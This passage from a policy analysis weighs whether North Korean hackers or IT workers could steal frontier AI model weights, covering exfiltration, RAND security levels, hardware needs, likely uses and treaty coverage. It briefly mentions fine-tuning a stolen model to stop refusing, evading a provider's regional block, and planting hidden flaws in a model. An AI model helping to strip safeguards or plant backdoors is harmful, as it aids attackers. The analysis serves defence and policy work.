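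Other US cases have been of similar size. In December 2024 prosecutors indicted 14 North Koreans who had used stolen identities to apply for dozens of jobs. We Got This Covered's *North Korea found a loophole in sanctions* describes a June 2025 case in which prosecutors said North Koreans had stolen 80 people's identities between 2021 and 2024 and got jobs at more than 100 US companies. The article also reports that some employers now ask applicants to insult Kim Jong Un, on the theory that a North Korean would not dare. American courts have mostly punished accomplices living in the United States, because the workers are abroad.

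Prosecutions and publicity do not seem to have deterred the workers. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Koreans to get jobs there, about twice as many as a year earlier (DiMolfetta 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Better detection could explain part of the increase, but Amazon's security chief said applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot.

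The workers prefer remote positions with good access to data and few responsibilities. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at Material Security, an email and data security company, found suspected North Korean workers who had got as far as onboarding at several firms. Some of those firms had left sensitive files open to any new account, so a worker there could have copied confidential documents on the first morning without hacking anything. The FBI told Fortune that North Korea uses the data its workers take for extortion and espionage.

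### Have North Koreans applied to AI laboratories?

There appears to be no public report of a North Korean IT worker employed at a frontier AI laboratory. Anthropic came closest to describing an attempt in the documents for its stock market listing in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them. Anthropic did not name North Korea in that sentence, and other governments also send people under false names. But given Amazon's figures, it would be surprising if none of these applicants were North Korean.

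In late 2025 security researchers found a fake job portal that imitated Anthropic and several other companies, and they linked it to North Korea. A researcher named Kinion, whose team discovered it, told CNN that he knew of no victims. He added that job seekers often hide their search from their current employer, so they are less likely to report anything suspicious. Such a portal endangers the applicant's current employer more than the company it imitates. An engineer at another AI laboratory who hoped to move to Anthropic would have been an ideal victim, in much the same position as the engineer at Binance.

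A North Korean might also find work at one of a laboratory's suppliers, such as Amazon, which provides much of Anthropic's computing power. Only a small fraction of Amazon's employees could have access to the machines that hold Anthropic's models, and nothing suggests that the suspected North Koreans applied for those jobs. Laboratories also buy software and services from many smaller companies, which probably check applicants less carefully than Amazon does.

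### Why weights are harder to steal than money

The Binance hackers needed a valid approval, which is a tiny amount of data, but someone stealing a model has to copy the whole model. Over a connection carrying one gigabit per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about four and a half hours but could set off an alarm. At ten megabits per second, slow enough to resemble an employee's ordinary internet use, it would take more than 18 days, giving the defenders more time to notice.

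*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND, describes the large size of the files as one of the defenders' main advantages, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. RAND also points out that most people who use a model do not need to read all its weights. A laboratory can let employees question the model or run experiments on it through an interface that does not let them copy the file.

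North Korean hackers have shown that they can stay hidden for a long time while stealing large amounts of data. South Korean police said in 2024 that Lazarus had copied about a terabyte from a court computer network between January 2021 and February 2023. The police could identify less than 1% of what it took. But a court is a much easier target than a well-run AI laboratory, and at the average pace of that theft, copying a two-terabyte model would take about four years, by which time the model would be obsolete. The hackers could presumably have gone faster, but nobody knows how much faster without someone noticing.

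Interruption would also hurt a model thief more than a cryptocurrency thief. The Binance hackers kept whatever they had transferred when the alarm went off, less the amount that exchanges later froze, whereas half of a model's weights would be almost useless. But a laboratory that notices the theft an hour too late can't freeze the stolen copy. Binance reacted so slowly that the hackers made dozens of further transfers after the first alert. A laboratory with similarly unprepared staff might not stop a fast copy in time.

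All this assumes that the weights are stored only on well-guarded servers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists stealing less secure extra copies among the ways thieves could obtain a model. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects them to confine weights to data centres. If a suitable copy were on an engineer's machine, a fake job interview might be enough to steal it.

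The best-known leaks of model weights so far came from copies that developers had given to others. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. The French developer Mistral confirmed a similar leak in 2024. Neither leak required hacking, and both models were far less capable than today's.

A thief could avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a hard drive. North Korea's IT workers are badly placed to do this, because their method depends on never turning up in person. North Korea would need to bribe or blackmail a real employee, or recruit an accomplice with access to a data centre. Its laptop farms show that it can find Americans willing to help for money. But stealing from a data centre is much more to ask than keeping laptops plugged in at home, and the accomplice would be far more likely to go to prison.

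### North Korea on RAND's scale

RAND's study provides the usual scale for how well a laboratory protects its weights. RAND interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and security staff at AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a matching security level for each. A laboratory at level 3, for example, should be able to withstand attackers in the first three classes.

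| Level | Most capable attacker that the laboratory should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

The classes describe operations more than countries, so North Korea does not belong to just one. Its IT workers fit the third class because they are insiders with ordinary technical skills. A laboratory at level 3 should be able to keep such a worker away from the weights even if it hired one by mistake.

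The hackers who robbed Binance are harder to classify. Like a criminal syndicate, they want money and rely on tricks such as fake interviews. But they work for a state, and they can spend five months on one target without fearing arrest at home. They probably fall between the third and fourth classes. If so, a laboratory at level 3 would stop many of their attempts but could not count on stopping them all.

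The fifth class seems out of reach for now. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026 as a first attempt to turn RAND's highest level into detailed requirements, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Nothing in Binance's account required such expertise. But this is weak evidence, because a group has no reason to use its best methods when a fake coding test will work. RAND's experts also agreed much less about what the strongest attackers can do than about what weaker ones can do, and several said that most advanced state attacks never become public.

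More money could move North Korea up the scale. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. After the freezes, the Binance hackers still had about $3.5 billion, more than four times the higher figure. Launderers will take a share, and much of the rest will probably go to the weapons programmes. But even a small part of the money could buy previously unknown software flaws from brokers or bribe a laboratory employee.

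RAND's estimates of what each class can do are also two years old, and RAND warned that they might change. With a model as good at finding flaws as Claude Mythos, North Korea's hackers could attempt things that only the best state agencies could do in 2024. Such models also help defenders find and repair flaws, and the leading laboratories had them first.

RAND scored each method by a single operation's chance of success against an average technology company, and noted that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. That matters for North Korea because it tries constantly and only has to succeed at one laboratory.

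### What the laboratories have done since

Laboratories do not publish their RAND level, so outsiders have to judge their security from the measures they disclose. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it was limiting how much data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This addresses the step at which a North Korean theft would most likely fail. But the security standard it adopted was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, which would include North Korea's hackers if they targeted Claude.

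Much of what has become public since then concerns employees and offices. Constantin, citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles and "tented spaces". In August 2025 the company made Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, its head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff. Meta's laboratory for its most advanced models has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

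Turnstiles do little to stop someone who works from another continent. Checking new employees' identities and monitoring their network activity would help more, and Anthropic told the Financial Times that it does both. Anthropic also warned in its listing documents that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure people after they had joined, which identity checks can't prevent because those employees are who they say they are.

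Researchers have designed much stronger protection. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes buildings for running finished models at level 5. They would use devices that let data travel in only one direction, and would separate the parts of the system so strictly that breaking into one would not give access to the others. The drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators could not easily change, both serious problems for a company that updates its models every few months and serves millions of customers online.

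A laboratory that protected its weights perfectly could still lose its training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas its research ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An IT worker in a modest job might well see some of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think companies might need government help to protect these ideas at levels 4 and 5, for instance with vetting employees. But unlike someone who stole the weights, someone who stole the ideas would still have to pay for the computing power to train a model.

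## What could North Korea do with stolen weights?

North Korea could probably run a stolen frontier model, because that would take only a few servers and some capable engineers. It could not train a successor, which would take tens of thousands of advanced chips, so the stolen model would be powerful but gradually go out of date. China's reaction might depend on whether North Korea kept the model, sold it or offered China a copy.

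### Running a model and training one

A computer runs a model by loading its weights into the chips' memory and putting each request through the same calculation, which leaves the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights repeatedly and takes far more computing. In Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026), Kim Min-jung of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy says that training a large language model from scratch usually requires tens of thousands of high-performance chips, a great deal of money and specialist staff.

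Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples, takes much less computing power. Kim Min-jung thinks a few older chips are enough, but that estimate is for free models with billions of weights. A frontier model would probably need more, since training normally takes several times as much memory as running the same model. Engineers can avoid most of that extra memory use by adding a small number of weights and adjusting only those. This way, North Korea might need only a handful of servers to stop a stolen model from refusing requests. It has people who understand the general method. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), from 38 North, a US-based publication on North Korea, identifies a researcher at Kim Il Sung University who published a paper in 2023 on adapting trained models to new tasks.

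Leading US developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so estimating the hardware North Korea would need requires assuming a size. Suppose the stolen model had a trillion weights, about as many as Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published in 2025. At one byte each, the weights would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory (141 per chip). That would leave only about 128 gigabytes for working memory, which holds the data for every conversation in progress. A few hackers could share such a server, but hundreds of AI agents reading long programs at the same time would need more machines.

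| Bytes per weight | Memory for a trillion weights | Eight-chip servers needed | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 2 | 256 GB |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 1 | 128 GB |
| ½ | 500 GB | 1 | 628 GB |

Storing each weight in fewer bytes requires rounding it, which makes the model slightly less accurate. A model five times as large would need five servers at one byte per weight.

North Korea could easily afford two servers. If a smuggler charged $1 million for each, they would cost $2 million, less than a thousandth of the roughly $3.5 billion that the Binance hackers kept after the freezes. Even North Korea's unreliable grid could supply the 10 kilowatts or so that each server would use at full load, about as much as eight or nine American homes. At the same price per server, 20,000 chips for training would cost $2.5 billion and need 25 megawatts before cooling. North Korea could just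 about afford that with the Binance money, but it would have to smuggle in 2,500 servers.

North Korea would find it easier to staff the running of a stolen model than the training of a new one. It has thousands of programmers in its IT workforce alone, and free software can divide a large model among several chips. But a stolen model might lack the operating instructions that come with open-weight models. If the thieves took only the weights, they would have to work out how the developer had arranged them, so they would probably try to steal the accompanying code too.

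### What North Korea does with AI now

The best evidence of North Korean hackers running their own models concerns Kimsuky, the group that mostly spies. In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security company, published an analysis of logs from servers that Kimsuky used to develop and control malware. The logs contained traces of three programs for running AI models on one's own computer: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Genians also found the pair of key files that Ollama creates when it first starts, so someone had run the program as well as downloaded it.

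The hackers had also set up a GPT4All feature that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. A spy agency could use this to find the valuable parts of a large stolen archive. Elsewhere, Genians found speech recognition software, which could turn stolen recordings into searchable text. It also found components for building AI agents and running models on graphics chips.

Much of this was fairly basic. The hackers had saved Korean-language tutorials on topics such as classifying images and transcribing audio. Genians found no large training datasets or fine-tuned models, and concluded that the group was still learning how to build existing AI into its attacks. The programs Genians found are also popular with hobbyists who run small models at home. Kimsuky evidently wants to run models privately, but the logs do not show whether it could run one spread across eight data-centre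 chips.

Kimsuky also uses commercial models. One of its hackers typed a question in Korean about how to turn off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, translated it into English with Google Translate and pasted it into ChatGPT. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but the hackers' computer was running software that can disguise a user's location.

OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes accounts that the company banned for possible links to North Korean groups. The account users had researched hacking tools, phishing and cryptocurrency targets. In another case, OpenAI banned Korean-speaking users who were developing malware. Their activity was consistent with North Korean hacking, but the company could not confirm who they were. OpenAI (2025) also found people using ChatGPT to prepare job applications that resembled those of North Korea's IT workers.

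Hackers also use AI coding assistants. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports on several attacks that Google linked to a suspected North Korean group. All of them targeted cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) describes another group that uses AI in attacks on cryptocurrency developers. Hutchins attributes this group to North Korea with high confidence and suspects that its members may have started out as fraudulent IT workers.

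North Korean hackers must now choose between a commercial model, whose developer can monitor their use and ban them, and a less capable free model that nobody can monitor. Stolen weights would give them a model as capable as the commercial one, without the monitoring. Threat reports such as OpenAI's would then contain much less about them, because the developer would no longer receive their requests.

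### Its own research

North Korea's published research is far behind the frontier. In June 2026, according to Radio Free Asia, its State Academy of Sciences described a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a design OpenAI released in 2019. The academy's researchers had trained the model on Korean text and built it into a handwriting recognition system. In November, state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which answers only questions about science and technology. *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* (Thompson, 2026) describes it as the country's first official state-run generative model. Nobody outside North Korea seems to know whether the chatbot's developers trained the model themselves or adapted a foreign one.

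Chinese universities have helped with some of this research. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched a database of academic publications for about 800 technical terms and found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023 that might involve AI, which put the country 145th in the world. Roughly 70 had Chinese co-authors. The most active Chinese partners included the Harbin Institute of Technology and Northeastern University, both in north-east China, near North Korea.

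The UN Security Council banned scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea in November 2016. Some of the papers may have come from projects that ended before the ban, and 38 North found no sign that the collaborations had direct military uses. Some of the search terms also covered statistical methods common in other fields. Still, the number of joint papers suggests that China did not strictly enforce the ban, and a Chinese researcher could help North Korean engineers with a stolen model in the same informal way.

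North Korea's hackers and AI researchers may be starting to work more closely together. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) cites reports that the Reconnaissance General Bureau is setting up a unit called Research Center 227 near the universities that train its hackers and AI specialists. It also describes an IT worker who interviewed with an AI-focused organisation and drew interest from about 20 other companies offering AI jobs on the same day. Some IT workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. IT workers might also bring home practical experience with large models that North Korean universities can't provide.

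### Getting the chips

The chips North Korea is known to have would not be enough to run a stolen frontier model well. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises a report by Kim Min-jung's institute, which found that North Korean researchers had developed programs that need little power or data for tasks such as recognising faces and imitating speech. According to Particle News, the same report identified Nvidia's consumer graphics cards in recent North Korean studies. A card with eight gigabytes of memory is adequate for that kind of work, but holding a trillion weights at one byte each would take 125 such cards, and the connections between the cards would make the model very slow.

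The Moscow Times (2025) quotes Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs the AI Institute at Kim Il Sung University, as saying that UN sanctions put "significant obstacles" in the way of international cooperation on AI. But smuggling two servers into the country would be much easier than equipping a research programme. North Korea has imported missile parts under sanctions, as well as luxury cars, which are much larger than servers.

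North Korea might not need to import advanced chips. As 38 North pointed out in January 2024, cloud companies rent them out over the internet, while sanctions and export controls mainly cover physical goods. It recommended that the companies check new customers more carefully. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese firms from using foreign data centres to get round its chip restrictions (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). The rule might catch a North Korean front company registered in China if the data centre discovered who the customer was, but it would do little about servers already inside China.

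Chinese companies have shown how a restricted buyer can get chips. US officials say Moonshot bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell systems and rented computing time from foreign cloud companies (Ferreira 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). A North Korean front would find it harder to pass suppliers' checks than Moonshot, a well-known developer with investors and customers, but it would need far fewer chips.

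Chang Guang, a smaller Chinese satellite firm, is a closer comparison. *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the firm used the chips to train a model that spots military targets, and later sold a satellite to Iran. The usual A800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a trillion weights at one byte each and leave 280 gigabytes free. A fairly modest Chinese company might therefore already own enough hardware to run a stolen frontier model. *Hidden Enablers*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that some companies in China have supplied North Korean IT workers with equipment, although nothing suggests that this included advanced chips.

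China's options would depend on where North Korea ran the model. North Korea could get servers more easily in a Chinese data centre, but China could also seize them more easily, while Chinese police couldn't reach servers in North Korea. North Korea could reduce the risk of losing the weights by keeping copies in both countries.

### Would free models do just as well?

Sceptics could argue that North Korea would gain little from a difficult theft, because many capable models are free and the best of them are only some months behind the frontier. If the hackers spent months getting into a laboratory, as they did with Binance, and then more time getting the model to run, much of its lead might have disappeared, since it would stay the same while the free models improved.

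This objection is fairly convincing when applied to deception. North Korean IT workers already manage with ordinary AI tools, and a fake recruiter like the one who deceived the Binance engineer needs plausible messages more than brilliant ones.

A lead of a few months could matter more in hacking than in, say, missile design, where a useful calculation stays useful. Defenders are looking for the same software flaws as hackers, and knowing about a flaw is worth much less once a company has repaired it. If defenders have had a newer model for six months, they may already have repaired many of the flaws that an older model can find. A hacker with the newer model would be competing with them on equal terms.

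But many organisations are slow to repair their systems, so hackers with free models can still do a lot of damage with flaws that have been known for months. A stolen model would be most valuable against well-defended targets, such as large banks and exchanges, which also have the most money.

Comparisons of published models may also understate a stolen model's advantage over free ones. The thief could take a model that its developer had kept from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.

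Good free models might also make China less willing to help. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should hunt for a stolen American model that was only somewhat better than the models their government lets Chinese companies give away.

### Hacking and fraud

North Korea would most likely use a stolen model for hacking first. It already has the hackers and the targets, and the model could start bringing in money with the next successful theft. The hackers could use it to look for flaws in a company's software, write malware, or search stolen messages for the engineer who controls a cryptocurrency wallet. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was already making hackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Those gains would probably increase with a better model and no provider able to close the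 hackers' accounts.

The number of chips would limit how much the hackers could do at once. With two servers, they might study a few rich targets thoroughly. Attacking thousands of companies would take more computing power, though free models could handle the simpler tasks.

China's interest in stopping this would depend largely on who the victims were. China banned cryptocurrency trading in 2021, so a model that only helped hackers rob cryptocurrency exchanges abroad would do Chinese institutions little direct harm. Chinese companies would be at greater risk if the hackers used the model to break into widely used software, since other criminals can often copy an attack once they have seen it. Chinese officials might then care more about learning the details of the flaws than about punishing the hackers.

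### Weapons research

Kim Jong Un toured major munitions factories in September 2026 and called for modernising weapons, partly through AI, according to *Kim Jong Un inspects weapons factories, calls for AI and automation upgrades* (Reddy, 2026).

A stolen model might help with the kinds of North Korean research that 38 North examined in January 2024. In a 2022 study, a program learned to fight simulated battles by trial and error. The researchers rewarded it for winning, for surviving longer and for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy. Other scientists used an algorithm to find better arrangements of fuel in a nuclear reactor. That work is civilian, but related expertise could help produce plutonium. A frontier model could write and check programs like these, and explain foreign research to people who rarely meet foreign scientists.

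A stolen model could also help engineers develop smaller models for particular weapons. A frontier model would be much too large to fit in a drone, but it could help write the software for a target-recognition model that does fit. Chang Guang's 16 chips suggest that training such a model takes fairly little hardware.

How much any of this would speed up the weapons programmes is uncertain. North Korea developed nuclear weapons and long-range missiles without frontier AI, and a model can't supply enriched uranium or carry out a flight test. Biological weapons may be a greater concern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. North Korea's trained scientists would probably have less need for basic advice than novices, but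 a model without safeguards might still help them solve a specific problem.

China would be unlikely to act over a modest improvement in North Korean missiles, since it has tolerated much larger ones. It would also have trouble detecting one, because weapons research is secret and outsiders could not easily tell what the model had contributed. An engineered pathogen would worry Chinese leaders more, since an outbreak in North Korea could cross the border within days.

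### Selling it

North Korea could sell copies to criminals or other governments. It has sold missiles abroad for decades, and weights would be much easier to deliver. But a buyer needs only one copy of a model and can resell it, so North Korea couldn't expect the repeat sales it gets with missiles. The price would fall with every sale, and each new buyer might reveal the theft.

If North Korea sold the weights, it would also lose its advantage, because other hackers would start finding the same flaws. It has already stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so it might decide that the model was worth more as a tool for the next theft. Or it could run the model on its own servers and charge criminals for access, as legitimate developers do. That would bring in money without giving the model away, but it would take more chips, and any customer could expose North Korea by talking to the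 police.

North Korean hackers could also threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. Some of the country's IT workers already have experience with extortion. Even without proof that every copy had been deleted, the developer might pay for a few months' delay to warn others and repair software.

A sale would probably give China its strongest reason to act. Once criminals or terrorists had copies, the theft would become the problem Bessent described, and some buyers might attack China. Neither North Korea nor China could then control what happened. China would therefore do best to intervene before the first sale, perhaps by privately warning North Korea that selling the model would have serious consequences.

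### Giving it to Russia or China

North Korea might get more by selling the weights to one friendly government than to many criminals. A government could pay in oil, food, weapons technology or diplomatic protection, and would have reasons to keep the deal secret.

Russia seems a plausible recipient. Its leading models are weaker than those of the United States or China, so it would gain more from a copy. Russia and North Korea are also developing the necessary contacts. Their 2024 treaty provides for cooperation in AI, and *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that the two officials agreed in October 2026 to increase exchanges in the field. Student exchanges are very different from trading stolen weights, but they would give specialists from both countries an ordinary reason to meet.

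China has good models of its own but not enough advanced chips. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a US congressional commission's finding that Chinese processors still lag behind American ones and that China's military is seeking Nvidia chips for AI weapons. Kim Min-jung points out that a single file containing an open-weight model can carry the results of computation on tens of thousands of chips across a border. Stolen weights would also give China the results of such computation, in a better model than any it could download.

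Chinese developers could use the copy to improve their own models. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that some already train on the answers of American models, which US officials have warned may violate intellectual property protections. With the weights, they would no longer need accounts that the American company could close. They could also see the model's probability for every possible next word, while a customer may see only the word it outputs. Those probabilities make it easier to train another model to imitate it.

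China would also have a defensive motive for acquiring the weights. Since Anthropic has not let any Chinese organisation use Mythos, a stolen copy of a similar model might be China's quickest way to find vulnerabilities in its own systems. Chinese officials could tell themselves that they were only getting a tool that American banks already had.

China might still refuse for several reasons. Its own intelligence agencies are probably better at hacking than North Korea's, so it could try to steal the weights itself. North Korea might have altered the copy, for instance by training the model to write programs with hidden flaws, and Chinese engineers could not be sure of finding every change. If the United States discovered the deal, it could end the talks and restrict chip exports further. The original developer might recognise the model's answers if a Chinese company sold products based on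 it, though the military or an intelligence agency could use it with less chance of discovery.

If China accepted a copy of the model from North Korea, it would want to keep others from getting one. It might then press North Korea hard not to sell the model to criminals or give it to Russia, while telling the United States that it knew nothing about the theft. If North Korea had already given Russia a copy, China would have less to gain from stopping the model from spreading and more reason to ask for a copy too.

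## Would an agreement on non-state actors cover North Korea?

An agreement written in the words Bessent has used probably wouldn't cover North Korea. North Korea has been a member of the United Nations since 1991, and the hackers most likely to steal a model work for its government, so a rule about terrorists and criminals wouldn't cover them. Most other proposals are for agreements led by the countries that build frontier models, and North Korea doesn't build any. But a carefully written agreement could cover the people in China whom the hackers would depend on.

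### The definition in Resolution 1540

The usual legal definition of a non-state actor comes from the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and binds all countries. It defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. Every member of the Council, including China, voted for the resolution.

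Whether someone meets the definition of a non-state actor depends on what they are doing at the time, not on their job. A North Korean officer who stole weights on orders would not meet it, but he would if he secretly sold a copy and kept the money, because he would then be acting for himself. Foreign investigators would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

The resolution does not specify whose law decides what is lawful, so American lawyers might argue that no state can lawfully authorise a theft, and that even an officer following orders is therefore a non-state actor. Neither the American nor the Chinese government would want this reading, because it would also make its own spies count as non-state actors whenever they broke another country's law.

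The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, but as Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, the text does not rely on a definition of "terrorist". An AI agreement could also avoid a dispute over that definition, but it would still have to deal with thieves who work for a state.

### How American and Chinese experts use the term

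Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. In the papers Brookings published from it, the American researcher Kyle Chan counts individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups" as non-state actors. Chan wants the American and Chinese governments to share information about people who try to misuse AI models, and to set up an emergency line. They could use the line if a private group disguised its attack as another country's. North Korea does the reverse, since its state employees pose as private programmers and recruiters. Investigators might therefore mistake a North Korean thief for a non-state actor until they found out who the employer was.

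Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that state and non-state activity can be neatly separated. Qi is thinking of companies, research groups and individual developers, who pass models and data across borders and work partly under state regulation. Qi does not discuss North Korean IT workers with Chinese employers, but the point applies at least as well to them.

Zheng Lefeng of Tsinghua notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was mainly about states, and that governments later used related rules to keep nuclear material from terrorists. For AI, however, Zheng proposes a system aimed only at non-state actors. Governments can easily agree on that term partly because it excludes them, so neither China nor the United States would have to limit its own AI development.

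Tsinghua CISS's March 2026 report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors reprints the papers by Qi and Zheng in Chinese alongside four others. In one of those four, the military law scholar Li Qiang uses "non-state actors" broadly, to include companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and loose alliances of hackers as well as terrorists and armed groups. Li lists unauthorised access to a model's weights among the methods such actors might use, so at least one Chinese expert has considered the theft of weights, though by non-state actors rather than states.

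The closest Li comes to discussing state-backed groups is a footnote that mentions reports that many non-state actors joined cyber operations on both sides of the Ukraine war. Volunteers who attack a government's enemies may be hard to classify, but officers of North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau are state employees.

No author in either collection mentions North Korea. They may all have been looking for a subject on which the two governments already agreed. That is a likelier reason than Chinese reluctance to name an ally, which would not explain why the Americans left North Korea out too.

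Later Chinese writing uses the term in the same way. Sun Chenghao refers to "terrorist organizations and other non-state actors" in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and gives terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups as examples. This is close to the official Chinese position. China's 2023 AI governance initiative called for joint efforts against misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime groups.

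"Rogue actors" is a looser term. The article republished by GCSP describes Bessent's proposed protocol as a way to keep advanced models from terrorists and "other rogue actors". American officials have often called North Korea a rogue state, so they might think the phrase includes North Korea, while Chinese officials might not. Both governments could sign an agreement containing the phrase and discover only after a theft that they interpret it differently.

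### Agreements led by the AI powers

Proposals for AI treaties focus more on states. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. They want to prevent anyone from building AI much better than people at every intellectual task. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited AI training and tried to bring in every other country. The coalition's non-proliferation measures would focus mainly on states that stayed out, beginning with export controls on chips. If a rogue actor tried to build such an AI anyway, members could apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then disrupt the work by other means.

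North Korea would be an obvious target for these measures if it stayed out of the agreement, but the proposed limits are poorly suited to stopping it from using a stolen model. The proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Neither limit would affect North Korea if it only ran the stolen model. Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored buildings. The two servers that North Korea might need would contain 16 H200 chips, which are about as fast as H100s, so it could run the model without exceeding that limit.

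Scher and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in their proposal. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as any further training, which would require more invasive measures. They want countries to stop before that point.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. North Korea would almost certainly fail that test. But sanctions already prevent it from buying such chips legally, and smuggling two servers would not count as exporting a large quantity.

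*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could each check that the other was following a bilateral deal. It assumes the most serious cheats would be governments able to spend billions of dollars on secret projects. Inspectors who checked Chinese data centres for large training runs might not notice a North Korean customer renting one server.

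*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) does mention theft by states. It describes non-proliferation as keeping dangerous resources or knowledge from "bad actors", a phrase that could include governments. It also warns that companies' security would probably not withstand well-resourced state attackers, but it notes that a state which stole research secrets might guard them against further theft. North Korea would have the same reason to guard stolen weights, at least until it decided to sell them.

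Some strategists instead expect AI powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate. That threat works best against a large training project. North Korea has none, and a stolen model running on two servers in an unmarked room would be difficult to find.

### Five thieves

The table shows whether each definition or rule would cover five hypothetical thieves or sellers of the same stolen model. "Terrorists and criminals" stands for lists such as Chan's and Xiao's. No author classifies cases like these, so the answers are inferences.

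| | Resolution 1540's definition | Terrorists and criminals | Li's wide definition | States outside an agreement | Anyone who takes or sells weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Terrorist cell** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Ransomware gang** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **North Korean military hacker** | No, if following orders | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **North Korean IT worker at a Chinese front company** | Only if acting for himself | Unclear | Probably, through the company | Yes, if acting for North Korea | Yes |
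| **Chinese broker who sells the file** | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |

The terrorist cell is the easiest to classify as a non-state actor. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, is almost as easy, even if the police in its country leave it alone, because tolerating a gang is different from authorizing it to act.

The IT worker is the hardest to classify. On paper he is a private employee of a Chinese company. Resolution 1540's definition would cover him if he took the file to blackmail a client and kept the ransom, but not if his superiors in North Korea ordered the theft. Under Li's definition, Chinese officials could treat the company as a private offender without determining who ordered the theft. That might suit them, because they could close the company down without accusing North Korea.

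The broker is a Chinese citizen selling stolen property, so almost any agreement would cover him unless he was working for Chinese intelligence. China could arrest him without taking a position on who stole the file. An agreement on non-state actors might therefore fail to cover North Korea but still be useful against its helpers, whom Chinese police could reach more easily.

### Three ways to close the gap

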